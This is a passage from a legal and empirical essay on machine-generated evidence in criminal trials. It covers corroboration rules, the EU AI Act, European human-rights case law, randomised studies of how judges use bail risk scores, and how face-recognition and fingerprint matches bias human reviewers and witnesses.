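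The second opinion would have to come from a different program, as in Lasagni's proposal. In *AI-Based Evidence in Criminal Trials?*, Gless, Lederer and Weigend (2024) distinguish a result's accuracy from its reliability, meaning how consistently it would recur under the same circumstances. Running one program twice tests only reliability. For example, a program that always underestimates the number of people in a DNA mixture will make the same mistake both times.

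Roth's other proposal would require additional evidence of guilt if a machine's result lies within a certain margin of error. Suppose the legal limit for drivers is 0.08 per cent alcohol in the blood and the breath-testing device has a margin of 0.005. A reading of 0.083 could come from a driver below the limit, so the prosecution would need more evidence, but a reading of 0.15 could be sufficient by itself. Unlike Gialuz's rule, this one makes the need for corroboration depend on the strength of the result. It works only if somebody has measured the margin, and it does not cover every kind of error, since a faulty device may return 0.15 for a sober driver.

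Roth suggests that such rules could be justified by accuracy, or by concern for dignity or public legitimacy when a machine result is the only evidence of guilt. Which ground is chosen affects what counts as adequate corroboration. A second program may improve accuracy, but it does not address a defendant's objection to being convicted on machine evidence alone.

Roth adds that the rules may need to differ for prosecution and defence, because the prosecution may find it easier to produce machine evidence. The burden of proof is another reason for different rules. A defendant needs only a reasonable doubt, and requiring him to corroborate a DNA result that excludes him would shift part of the prosecution's burden onto him. She presents these ideas as possibilities and does not insist on any particular rule.

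A rule for trials also does little for defendants who are never tried. Gless and colleagues describe a Swiss politician whom prosecutors accused of injuring someone by driving while too drowsy. The accusation was based on data from his car's drowsiness detector. He accepted a penalty order, which a Swiss prosecutor can issue without a trial unless the accused objects. Gless and colleagues point out that a manufacturer may set a detector to go off at the first sign of drowsiness to reduce its own liability. That is sensible for a warning, but it makes the alarm weaker evidence that the driver was unfit to drive.

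### Facts that come first, and evidence that decides the case

Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that assess or predict the risk of a person committing a crime based solely on profiling or on the person's personality traits and characteristics. The ban does not apply to systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in criminal activity if that assessment is "already based on objective and verifiable facts" directly linked to the activity. The facts must therefore come before the system's output, whereas Gialuz's rule allows a person to receive the output before the other evidence.

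The order in the AI Act can help a detective form a view of the case before the software influences her. If she starts with a fingerprint on the till, she has some evidence against which to judge the software's output. If she starts with a name from the software, she may interpret ambiguous facts to fit that person. But the article does not specify how strong the facts must be, and its scope is narrow. It does not cover a DNA ratio, which is not a prediction about a person. Whether it covers a tool like COMPAS is debatable. Past convictions are objective facts, but using them to predict someone's behaviour is itself a form of profiling. The exception also concerns involvement in a crime, which does not clearly include a bail judge's estimate of a defendant's future behaviour.

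The European Court of Human Rights has a broader test, which it developed for witnesses whom the defence could not question. It used to treat a trial as unfair if the conviction rested solely or to a decisive degree on such a witness's statement. In *Al-Khawaja and Tahery v. United Kingdom* (2011), the Court relaxed this rule, holding that a trial can be fair even if the statement is decisive, provided strong safeguards make up for the missing questioning. It defined decisive evidence as evidence likely to determine the outcome of the case, and held that the stronger the supporting evidence, the less likely an untested statement is to be decisive.

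The Court found no violation in the case of Al-Khawaja, a doctor tried for indecently assaulting two patients. One patient died before the trial and the jury heard her written statement, but the other gave a similar account in person. The Court found that Tahery's trial had been unfair. His conviction for a stabbing rested on the statement of a frightened witness who did not appear, and who was the only person who claimed to have seen him do it.

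The test is about human witnesses, so lawyers can extend it to software only by analogy. The analogy is plausible if the defence cannot examine how a program reached its result. Roth makes a similar argument about the American right to confront witnesses, comparing accusatory software to the sworn written statements that English prosecutors once used instead of live testimony. The European Court has also applied related standards to digital evidence. In *Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023), it found a trial unfair because the accused had no genuine opportunity to challenge the decisive evidence, which was data about the use of a messaging app.

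In these cases, unlike under a strict rule of corroboration, a lack of supporting evidence is a problem because the defence could not test the main evidence. If defence experts could examine a DNA program thoroughly, the "sole or decisive" test would not prevent a conviction based on the program's ratio alone.

### The objection from free evaluation

A strict rule would prevent that conviction, so it needs an exception to the free evaluation of evidence. Lawmakers would decide, without knowing the facts of any case, that a whole class of evidence is insufficient on its own.

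English courts have had to decide whether DNA evidence alone can support a conviction. In *R v Tsekiri* (2017), the evidence linking the defendant to a robbery was DNA on the door handle of the victim's car. The chance that an unrelated person would match was one in a billion. The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction and ruled that a jury can consider a case that depends solely on DNA left at the scene. Whether the evidence is sufficient depends on facts such as whether there is another explanation for the DNA, whether the object is connected with the crime, and how easily someone could have moved it. In *R v Ogden* (2013), the same court had quashed a burglary conviction that rested on DNA from a scarf, which is easy to carry from place to place. A fixed rule requiring corroboration would have led to an acquittal in both cases, although the evidence in *Tsekiri* was much stronger.

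Supporters reply that the rule restricts only convictions and leaves the judge free to weigh the evidence. She may find the output convincing or worthless, and she may always acquit. The rule never obliges her to convict, as positive rules of legal proof could. They therefore consider Article 192 compatible with free evaluation. Errors caused by the rule also mostly favour the defendant, and criminal law generally prefers a wrongful acquittal to a wrongful conviction.

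The reply is reasonable for verdicts, but it understates the rule's drawbacks. If the output has convinced the judge and she must still acquit, the rule overrides her conclusion. It may also distort how she weighs the other evidence, because a judge who is already sure of guilt and needs one more item has a motive to overvalue a weak one, such as a vague description from a passer-by. A rule of corroboration can also become too technical. In England, the case law on what counted as corroboration grew so complex that the Law Commission recommended abolishing the compulsory warnings to juries, and Parliament did so in 1994. English judges now decide case by case whether to give one.

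The reply does not work for bail and sentencing, where there is no conviction to prevent. If every risk score needed corroboration, a judge would need other reasons to release a low-risk defendant as well as to detain a high-risk one. To protect liberty, the rule would have to apply only to scores that count against the defendant.

The objection is therefore strongest for outputs like the DNA match in *Tsekiri*, where scientists have measured how rare a matching profile is and the defence can question them. It is much weaker for a secret program that nobody outside the company that makes it has tested. A judge may have little basis for being convinced by such a program, so less is lost when a rule overrides her free evaluation of the evidence.

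### How much support, for which claim, and how independent?

None of these rules defines how much support is enough. A match that would occur by chance once in a billion people has a likelihood ratio of about a billion. If any of 30 million men could have left the DNA, and nothing else distinguishes them, the odds that the suspect left it are about 33 to 1, a probability of 97 per cent. If other evidence shows that the culprit is one of the 300,000 men in the suspect's home town, the probability rises to more than 99.9 per cent. With a likelihood ratio of only 10,000, the probability is about 3 per cent even after the evidence about the town is included. Both cases satisfy a rule that merely demands other evidence. The fact that the suspect lives in the town would also satisfy a police policy that forbids arrests on a face match alone.

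The rules also differ on which claim needs support. The calculation concerns who left the DNA, while most of the questions in *Tsekiri* concern how it got there. A witness who saw the suspect beside the car would help answer both questions, but a laboratory record showing that nobody mixed up the samples would help answer only the first. *Baskerville* required support for the claim that the accused took part in the crime. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin required support for the sentence, which is a decision rather than a factual claim. A rule for machine outputs would have to specify whether the other evidence must show that the output is correct, that the defendant is guilty, or that the decision is justified.

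Independence, a word both the English and Wisconsin courts used, is the least clear of the requirements. For an accomplice, it means at least that he cannot corroborate himself by repeating his story to someone else. Repetition is harder to see with software, as with Loomis's record and the score calculated from it. The Italian courts come closest to a usable test when they reject accomplices who learned their story from each other. Applied to software, this test would require a court to find out where the supporting evidence came from and whether the software's output or data had helped produce it.

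## Do judges keep their own judgement when they see a risk score?

A risk score may influence a judge's impression of a defendant before she uses that impression to support the score. Nobody could establish whether this happened to the judge who sentenced Loomis, but researchers can study how scores influence judges in general by comparing the decisions they make with and without seeing a score.

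### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) report what they believe is the first real-world randomised trial of how risk scores affect judges' decisions. The trial, in Dane County, Wisconsin, used the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) at the first hearing after an arrest. At that hearing, the judge mainly chooses between a signature bond, where the accused only signs a promise to return to court, and cash bail, where the accused must deposit money to be released.

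Court staff numbered the cases in the order they arrived and calculated a PSA for each one. The judge received a printout only if the case number was even. The printout gave scores for the risk that the accused would miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. It also included a recommendation of signature bond or cash bail, and the age and criminal history behind the scores. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and the lawyers sometimes added details, such as whether the accused had a job or family nearby.

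Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 of these cases. Their counts include how often the judge's decision matched a recommendation that the judge never saw:

| | Judge did not see the PSA (943 cases) | Judge saw the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail where the PSA recommended cash bail | 43% (149 of 344) | 52% (173 of 335) |
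| Cash bail where the PSA recommended a signature bond | 15% (89 of 599) | 11% (70 of 613) |
| Cash bail in all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Three-quarters of the decisions in the right-hand column followed the PSA, but the judge would have agreed with most of those recommendations without seeing them. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that showing the judge the printout raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. Without it the judge disagreed with about 30 per cent of the recommendations, so seeing it removed a little under a fifth of the disagreements. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say judges followed the PSA in 70 per cent of cases when they saw it, but that is the rate for cases in which the judge did not see it.

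When the judge saw the PSA printout, cash bail became more common where the PSA recommended it and less common where it did not. The two changes cancelled out, so comparing only the overall rates of cash bail would have hidden the PSA's apparent influence. Where the PSA recommended cash bail, the accused person's chance of having to pay rose by about eight percentage points, although the exact figure is uncertain with samples of this size.

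Imai and colleagues also found hints that the printout may have affected women and men in opposite ways. Women received cash bail in 21 per cent of cases without the printout and 16 per cent with it, while the rate for men rose from 26 to 28 per cent. The researchers call this evidence suggestive, and differences that small could be due to chance.

### Did the score reduce mistakes?

Ben-Michael and colleagues count a decision as an error if the judge gives a signature bond to someone who goes on to offend, or cash bail to someone who would not have offended on a signature bond. Nobody can observe the second kind of error directly, because the judge did not give that person a signature bond.

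The random assignment gets around this by making the two groups alike, so each should contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. If the judge gives signature bonds to more of these people in one group, she must be imposing unnecessary cash bail on fewer of them. Researchers can therefore work out the difference in unnecessary bail between the groups from the cases they can observe.

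In the data of Imai and colleagues, the group without the printout had 211 people who received signature bonds and then committed a new crime, and the group with it had 202 (22.4 and 21.3 per cent of each group's cases). People who received signature bonds and did not offend made up 52.4 and 53.1 per cent. On these figures, the printout reduced mistaken signature bonds by 1.1 percentage points and unnecessary cash bail by 0.7, but neither change is distinguishable from chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues, using slightly updated data and a more elaborate method, found no significant change in either error, overall or by race or sex.

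The PSA may still affect errors. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval from the raw counts runs from a decrease of about nine percentage points to an increase of more than five, which excludes a dramatic effect but not a useful or harmful one. The 1,891 cases are only about 40 per cent of those in the trial, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present their results as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final findings.

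The same judge decided cases in both groups and may have learned from the printouts how the PSA rates people, then applied that knowledge to odd-numbered cases. If so, the trial understates the tool's influence. Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that earlier cases did not affect later ones, and they use only each person's first arrest to make this assumption more credible. The printout also combined the scores with a summary of the person's record, so the trial cannot show how much of the influence came from the scores and how much from the summary.

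### Why judges depart from a score

According to *Judging Risk*, an article on how judges in Virginia use risk scores, the state was the first to build risk assessment into its sentencing guidelines, so that the lowest-risk drug and property offenders could receive alternatives to prison. The scores are advisory. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentencing in response to the scores but departed from the recommendations in systematic ways. The reform did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment.

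In a 2019 working paper, Stevenson and Doleac reported that offenders with higher risk scores received longer sentences and those with lower scores shorter ones, but that judges appeared to use the scores less over time. Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found a similar pattern in Kentucky, where a 2011 law required judges to consider a risk assessment at bail. Judges changed how they set bail at first, then drifted back towards their old habits. If judges were gradually handing their decisions over to the software, the scores should have become more influential over time, not less.

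Some of the departures in Virginia had a good legal reason. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges were consistently lenient with young offenders despite their high risk of reoffending. Youth raises a risk score, but courts have long treated it as a reason for a milder sentence because they consider young people less to blame. A judge who gives a 19-year-old with a high score a short sentence may therefore agree with the prediction but override the recommendation because it is based only on risk, while she must also consider blame.

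Judges also depart from the tool's recommendations in ways that are harder to defend. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges tended to give married or employed offenders more lenient sentences than the tool recommended, and Black offenders harsher ones. They suggest bias as a possible explanation. Judges who are free to depart from a score can consider an offender's blame, but their prejudices can also affect the sentence.

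In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2025), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied whether 62 bail judges improved on an algorithm's predictions when they overrode it. Because the court assigned cases at random, the researchers could compare the results of judges who overrode the algorithm in different ways. In a 2023 version of the study, about 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm.

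The two groups seem to have used the information in the file differently. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi recount that the better judges were less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, although such an address does little to predict whether someone will miss court or offend. Both groups exercised their own judgement, and an override rate would not have distinguished between them.

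Engel, Linhardt and Schubert (2025), in *Code Is Law*, studied the predictions of the risk tool COMPAS, not how judges respond to them. Using data published by the news organisation ProPublica, they found that the predictions lean towards detention, and that a correction could make them more accurate overall and less biased against Black and young defendants. The correction would slightly increase the risk of releasing someone who then commits a crime. They argue that legislators and courts should make this trade-off openly.

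### Laboratory volunteers and Spanish police

In early laboratory experiments, people also gave algorithmic advice limited weight. Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, asked members of the public to predict whether defendants would reoffend and then showed them an algorithm's advice. The participants changed their predictions in 7 per cent of cases, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi.

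In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) found that volunteers who saw an algorithm's predictions were more accurate than those who did not, but less accurate than the algorithm. On average, they would have been more accurate if they had followed it more. They were also poor at judging the algorithm's accuracy and their own. Seeing its predictions reduced false alarms for both Black and white defendants, but the effect on predictions for high-risk defendants differed by race. The volunteers did not have a judge's training or responsibility for a real person.

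Critics often cite a figure about police officers as evidence of deference to risk scores. Officers in Spain use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported domestic violence will be attacked again. An officer answers about 35 questions, and the software returns a risk level that determines how much protection the woman receives. Spanish officials told the *New York Times* in 2024 that officers accepted the level in about 95 per cent of cases, and a 2022 audit by the Eticas Foundation, a Spanish research group, gave the same figure.

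The figure is weak evidence of whether the officers examined the ratings. They could raise the level but not lower it, so an officer who thought a rating too high could not record that. The officers' own answers also produced the rating, which makes agreement more likely. Most importantly, nobody knows which levels they would have chosen without the software. The Wisconsin judge agreed with about 70 per cent of recommendations without seeing them, and the Spanish officers must also have agreed with some ratings because they would have chosen the same level anyway. The figure also describes the system before Spain introduced its successor, VioGén 2, in 2025.

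There are still reasons to expect police officers to defer to risk scores more than judges do. An officer may have to rate a case within hours, without an opposing lawyer to point out what the questionnaire missed. A judge at a bail hearing is also short of time, but she usually hears from both sides. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that research on automation bias in other fields suggests workload affects how people respond to automated advice. Judges in an overloaded court might therefore respond to risk scores more like police officers than like the judges in Dane County.

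### Telling deference from agreement

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had modest effects at most and that the available evidence does not suggest over-reliance. They add that good studies have covered only a few tools, overwhelmingly in the United States, and that researchers need to follow judges for longer to see whether their behaviour changes.

The conclusion that effects are modest depends partly on what counts as modest. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review includes a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies by Viljoen and colleagues (2019), which found that the odds of incarceration where courts used a risk tool were 0.63 times the odds elsewhere. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this reduction small, but if 30 per cent of defendants would otherwise go to jail, it would lower the rate to about 21 per cent, keeping many people out of jail. The better reason for doubting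 a large effect is that more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

Their conclusion about over-reliance rests mainly on frequent overrides and the tool's fading influence in Virginia. These findings suggest that judges don't copy whatever the software returns, but they don't show that judges examine the scores. A judge who distrusts all software and ignores every score would also have a high override rate. The tool's influence can fade because judges have learned its weaknesses or because they have stopped reading the scores.

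The findings may not extend to other machine outputs. Bail judges assess people's risk every working day, so they can compare a score with their own view, but few judges could form an independent view of a DNA mixture. Their confidence in overriding a risk score is therefore not evidence of how they would treat a likelihood ratio for a DNA mixture.

Even a randomised trial like the one in Dane County measures how much scores influence judges, not whether judges defer to them. A judge who assesses a score carefully and finds it informative will sometimes change her mind, as she should. If she has the information to tell good scores from bad ones, she will follow the good ones more often, whereas a judge who defers will follow both equally often.

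An experiment could test this by giving sitting judges the files of closed cases. One group would see no score. A second would see a high score with nothing in the file to contradict it. A third would see the same high score with a list of its inputs that includes someone else's conviction, and the file would contain enough to reveal the mistake. Suppose that 30 per cent of the first group would detain the defendant, and 50 per cent of the second. A figure of nearly 30 per cent in the third group would indicate that the judges were checking the score, while 50 per cent would indicate that they were not.

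Researchers can't ethically plant false scores in real cases, but they can study mistakes that have already happened. *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion* (Bushway, Owens and Piehl, 2012) used human errors in calculating recommended sentences to study how far the recommendation itself affected judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite its results as evidence of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees. Researchers could do the same with risk scores wherever courts keep both the score and its inputs. They can also compare people just above and just below the high-risk threshold, who are nearly identical. A sudden jump in detention at the threshold would suggest that judges respond to the label more than to the person.

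### Should the judge have the last word?

Ben Green, who ran one of the laboratory experiments with Chen, thinks that the usual legal response, requiring human oversight, makes these problems worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot do what such policies expect of them. They cannot reliably tell when an algorithm is wrong, and training or explanations do little to help. But the promise of human oversight makes a tool look safe, so governments adopt tools they could not otherwise defend. When something goes wrong, the official who made the final decision is blamed instead of the agency that bought the tool or the company that made it.

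Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review the proposal and reject it.

The Wisconsin trial supports half of his argument. The judge often disagreed with the PSA, so the judge's power to make the final decision was more than a formality. But Ben-Michael and colleagues found no sign in the overrides that seeing the recommendations made the judge better at rejecting the wrong ones. An oversight rule that relies on judges to catch the tool's errors needs evidence that they can, and so far that evidence is poor for most judges.

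Judges would still make mistakes under Green's proposal, some of them serious. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), whose study Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss, trained an algorithm on bail cases and compared its predictions with judges' decisions. The judges released people with a predicted risk of 75 per cent at nearly the same rate as people with a risk of 48 per cent. They gave too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people accused of minor offences and treating low-risk people accused of serious offences as dangerous. In simulations, the algorithm's choices could have reduced crime, measured mainly as missed court dates, by up to 24.7 per cent, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9 per cent.

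Removing the software would not make judges independent either. In 1975, long before the current tools, Ebbesen and Konečni found that bail judges claimed to weigh many factors but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. A judge who copies that recommendation defers as much as one who copies a score, and the prosecutor has a stake in the outcome.

Autonomy and accuracy therefore conflict when a tool predicts better than the judge. That was not the case in Dane County, where simply following the PSA would have led the court to impose unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate that the judge's decisions were preferable for anyone who considers unnecessary cash bail at least 1.78 times as bad as a mistaken signature bond. Below that ratio, the data were inconclusive, and the PSA was not clearly better at any weighting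 they tested. By deferring to it, the judge would have given up her autonomy with no gain in accuracy. Kleinberg's algorithm was much more sophisticated than the PSA, but its advantage appeared in simulations in which no judge decided whether to follow it.

The conflict is weaker at sentencing than at bail, because even a tool that predicts perfectly could recommend a sentence the offender does not deserve.

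The measure of accuracy is also open to dispute. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, point out that there are data on who gets arrested but no reliable data on who commits crimes. They argue that rearrest data magnify racial disparities, so an algorithm can score well by predicting where the police will make arrests. Suppose a judge releases a man because she thinks his long record mostly reflects heavy policing of his street, and the police then arrest him again for something a similar man across town does unnoticed. Her decision will be recorded as an error. This weakens any claim that judges should defer to the tool because it is more accurate. But it does not excuse the weaker judges in Angelova's study, because jailing someone over an out-of-state address does not correct for bias in the data.

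### Deciding before seeing the score

One remedy would be for the judge to record a provisional decision before seeing the risk score, then confirm or change it afterwards with a short reason. This would keep the decision with the judge and make the score's influence visible. At the bail hearing of the 23-year-old accused of theft, the judge would read the file, hear the lawyers and enter "release" before opening the score. If she then changed her decision to cash bail, the record would show that the score had made the difference, and the defendant's lawyer could challenge it. If the Wisconsin courts had worked this way, the judge who sentenced Loomis could have pointed to a record made before he saw the COMPAS score.

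Experiments in other fields suggest that it matters whether people make their own judgement before they see an AI's advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several ways of making people think before they accepted an AI's advice about food, including having them decide first. These methods reduced the tendency to follow wrong advice more than explanations did, but people tended to dislike the ones that worked best.

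In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists who examined X-rays with the help of an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to agree with it, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Recording an answer seems to have made them more attached to it. It did not lengthen the task, which matters for a bail court with a few minutes per case.

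None of these participants was a judge, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review of research up to 2025 describes no trial of the method in court. If judges react like the radiologists, recording a view first will protect their autonomy partly by making them more stubborn. That would do little harm with a tool like the PSA in Dane County, which was harsher than the judge and no more accurate, but it would lead to more mistakes with a tool that predicted better than the judge. Before adopting the method, a court should therefore know how well its tool performs and test the method on some of its cases.

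It would also have to keep the score from the judge until she had decided, which is difficult. Loomis's scores were in his sentencing report, alongside facts the judge needed, and a prosecutor may mention a score in argument or base a recommendation on it. A judge who has used the same tool for years can probably guess the score from the defendant's age and record.

A busy judge could also defeat the purpose by entering the same provisional decision in every case and then changing it to match the score. A court administrator could spot this if her first entries were all "release" and her final decisions nearly always matched the tool. An ordinary file contains only the final decision, so the administrator could not tell her apart from a colleague who had worked through every case.

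A judge will naturally feel more confident in both her provisional view and the risk score when they agree. But she has little reason to be more confident if both are based on the same criminal record, as they partly were in Loomis's case.

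## When does other evidence really support a machine's result?

A judge who has read a man's criminal record learns little from a risk score calculated from it. The same problem can be harder to see with a face match and a witness, or with two DNA programs. Other evidence is independent of a machine's output if it is no more likely to be wrong when the output is wrong. Independent evidence may still agree with the output most of the time. An accurate face search and a witness with a good memory will often point to the same man because he committed the crime. They are not independent if something also makes them likely to point to the same innocent man.

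### A match, a witness and a phone

The earlier DNA calculations used the odds form of Bayes' rule, multiplying the odds by a likelihood ratio. A second piece of evidence means multiplying again, but its likelihood ratio must take the first piece as given. After a face match, the ratio for a witness identification depends on how often witnesses pick innocent men whom a computer has selected for their faces, rather than innocent men in general.

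In an invented example, the police search for a thief's face among 1,000,000 photographs of different people, one of whom is the thief. The software matches the thief 90 per cent of the time and wrongly matches each of the others 1 time in 100,000. A search therefore produces about ten false matches on average, so a matched person is only about 8 per cent likely to be the thief, even though the match has a likelihood ratio of 90,000. If there is only an even chance that the thief's photograph is in the database, the probability falls to about 4 per cent.

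The police then show a witness six photographs, including one of the matched man. Suppose witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60 per cent of the time and an innocent one 10 per cent of the time. We would expect the 10 per cent figure if 60 per cent of witnesses picked somebody and all six faces were equally plausible. A pick then has a likelihood ratio of 6 and raises the probability that the man is the thief to about 35 per cent.

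Witnesses are more likely to pick an innocent man if the software selected him for looking like the thief. If they pick such a man 50 per cent of the time, the ratio falls to 1.2.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio of the added evidence | Probability that he is the thief |
|---|---|---|
| Match alone | – | 8% |
| Match, and a pick from a line-up where an innocent suspect does not stand out | 6 | 35% |
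| Match, and a pick from a line-up where an innocent suspect looks like the thief | 1.2 | 10% |
| Match, and phone records placing him at the shop | 1,000 | 99% |

The case file could look identical in the second and third rows, with the same witness signing the same form. Only someone who knows how the suspect came to be in the line-up can tell which row applies.

The phone records are useful because they are both strong and independent. A man's resemblance to the thief has no effect on which mast his phone used. Even weak evidence can be more useful than the contaminated line-up if it is independent. If a shop assistant heard the thief speak with an accent that half the people in the database share, and the matched man has it, the probability that he is the thief rises from 8 to about 15 per cent.

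Independence can also depend on how the police ran the search. If they searched only photographs of people who live near the shop, many innocent people who matched would also have phones near it, and the ratio for the phone records could be far below 1,000.

### How a match shapes the evidence that follows

Besides the suspect, a line-up contains fillers, people whom the police know to be innocent and usually choose because they resemble the suspect. The American Civil Liberties Union, a civil-rights organisation, explains in a court complaint quoted in Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* that the software selects a falsely matched man for his resemblance to the culprit, while the fillers only resemble the matched man. He is therefore likely to be the closest to the witness's memory, even if the witness is careful and the officer gives no hints. Fitzgerald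 (2026), in *When Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) Goes Wrong*, describes a case in which a witness made an identification from a set of photographs after a mistaken match.

A second witness does little to solve this. In the invented example, two picks from the contaminated line-up raise the probability to only about 11 per cent, because both witnesses saw the same lookalike. Two picks by separate witnesses from a fair line-up would raise it to about 76 per cent.

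Witnesses may not notice the problem either. PsyPost reported on research by the psychologist Melissa Colloff into suspects with distinctive features. She warns that unfair line-ups could make it harder for witnesses to judge how far to trust their own identifications. If so, a witness's confidence would be a poor guide to whether the line-up had worked.

Witnesses can also change their evidence because of what they learn afterwards. Lisa Hasel and Saul Kassin showed this in a 2009 experiment on confessions. Participants saw a staged theft and viewed a line-up that did not contain the thief. Two days later, the researchers told them which member of the line-up had supposedly confessed or denied guilt. Among participants who heard that someone other than their pick had confessed, 61 per cent changed their answer. Among those who had picked nobody, half then picked the man who had supposedly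 confessed. A court that heard only the final answers would think it had both a confession and an independent eyewitness. Telling a witness that "the computer" has identified someone could have a similar effect, although the experiment did not test that.

Experts are also susceptible to bias. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) describes an early study in which fingerprint examiners re-examined prints they had already judged. When the examiners believed that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi, they changed 17 per cent of their earlier judgements. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a systematic review by Cooper and Meterko, which found 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines that showed an influence of confirmation bias.

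A match can also weaken a case file by discouraging detectives from looking for evidence that contradicts the match. Suppose an employer's time records would clear half of all innocent suspects. If a detective checks the matched man's records and they do not clear him, the odds that he is the thief double, and the probability rises from 8 to 15 per cent. If the detective never checks, the probability should stay at 8 per cent. The file contains no alibi in either case, and a judge may count that against the defendant even when nobody looked for one.

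### Reviewers who know the machine's answer

An officer who compares the thief's image with the matched photograph seems to provide a second opinion. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) tested how people judge faces when they already know someone else's answer. They showed volunteers 12 difficult pairs of photographs. A control group saw only the photographs. The rest also saw a label stating that a computer, or another person, had judged the faces to be the same person or different people. For each pair, half of these volunteers saw "same" and half saw "different", regardless of the correct answer.

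| | Said "same" when the photographs showed different people | Said "same" when they showed one person |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 19% | 70% |
| Label said "same" | 25% | 72% |
| Label said "different" | 17% | 66% |

The labels had almost the same effect whether they came from a computer or a person, although more volunteers distrusted other people's ability to identify faces than distrusted a computer's. Howard and colleagues also found that the "same" label led volunteers to require less resemblance before saying that two photographs showed one person. The labels did not make volunteers detectably worse at telling faces apart, so reminding reviewers to pay attention may do little good.

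These figures suggest that seeing the label only moderately weakens a reviewer's verdict as evidence. A verdict of "same" has a likelihood ratio of about 3.7 without a label and 2.9 with a "same" label. In the invented example, that verdict would raise the probability from 8 per cent to about 25 per cent without the label and about 21 per cent with it.

A greater problem may be that real false matches differ from ordinary pairs of faces. Howard and colleagues note that the same facial features may cause both people and algorithms to make mistakes, so a reviewer who has never seen the software's answer could still repeat its error. Fingerprint examiners face the same difficulty. *Beyond minutiae*, a study of their expertise, notes that database searches return prints that are more alike as the algorithms improve. The FBI's wrong identification of a suspect in the 2004 Madrid train bombings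 began with such a search. In *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, Dror and Wertheim (2011) explain that the two prints were remarkably similar, which contributed to the mistake, and that only a system able to search tens of millions of prints could have found such a close one.

Dror and Wertheim's own experiment is unusually realistic because the participants were 23 qualified fingerprint examiners who did not know they were in a study. Along with their normal casework, the examiners received computer-generated lists of 10 or 20 candidates for each of 160 crime-scene marks. The researchers had chosen marks of low and medium quality. Most lists did not contain the true match. In the rest, the researchers placed it at or near either the top or the bottom. Each examiner made 2,400 comparisons, for a total of 55,200.

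The true match's position in the computer's list affected the examiners' decisions, especially when they spent little time on a comparison. When they wrongly declared a match, they were more likely to have chosen a print near the top of the list, sometimes even though the correct print was further down. Changing the computer's similarity scores had no such effect. An examiner's agreement with the top candidate is weaker support than it looks, because the ranking influenced that decision.

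Stewart and Kukucka ran a similar test with faces in 2025. They asked 149 members of the public to compare a culprit's image with three candidates, none of whom was believed to be the culprit. In one task the researchers randomly gave the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants thought the man with the highest score looked most like the culprit, rating his similarity at an average of 4.2 out of 7, against 3.2 for the man with the lowest. But the scores did not affect whom they identified, and each candidate received about a third of the picks.

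In the other task, the researchers randomly assigned biographical details to the men. One had supposedly committed similar crimes, one had been in prison when the crime happened, and one had served in the Coast Guard. Among participants who picked anyone, 51 per cent chose the man with the criminal past. Another 26 per cent chose the man who had been in prison, even though he could not have committed the crime, perhaps because some participants noticed only that he had been in prison. If a judge hears that a reviewer identified the defendant and then separately considers his criminal record, she may count that record twice.

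Stewart and Kukucka's results do not show how large the bias would be among trained examiners. Most participants also did badly on a memory check about the candidates. The task with scores used white faces and the one with biographical details used Black faces, so the difference between the two results could be due to the faces instead of the information. Training is not an obvious solution, however. Stewart and Kukucka report that professional facial examiners have made errors about 30 per cent of the time in simulated searches. The one study they know of that directly compared how easily forensic experts and novices are biased found crime-scene investigators and students equally affected.

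Reviewers seem to depend more on the software when working conditions are difficult. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found that the algorithm's decisions influenced people more when masks hid part of the face, as a hood or scarf might in shop footage. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports that people also relied more on automation when they were short of time. It describes an earlier experiment in which people followed an algorithm's labels even after the researchers told them to ignore the labels.

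### Two programs and one fingernail sample

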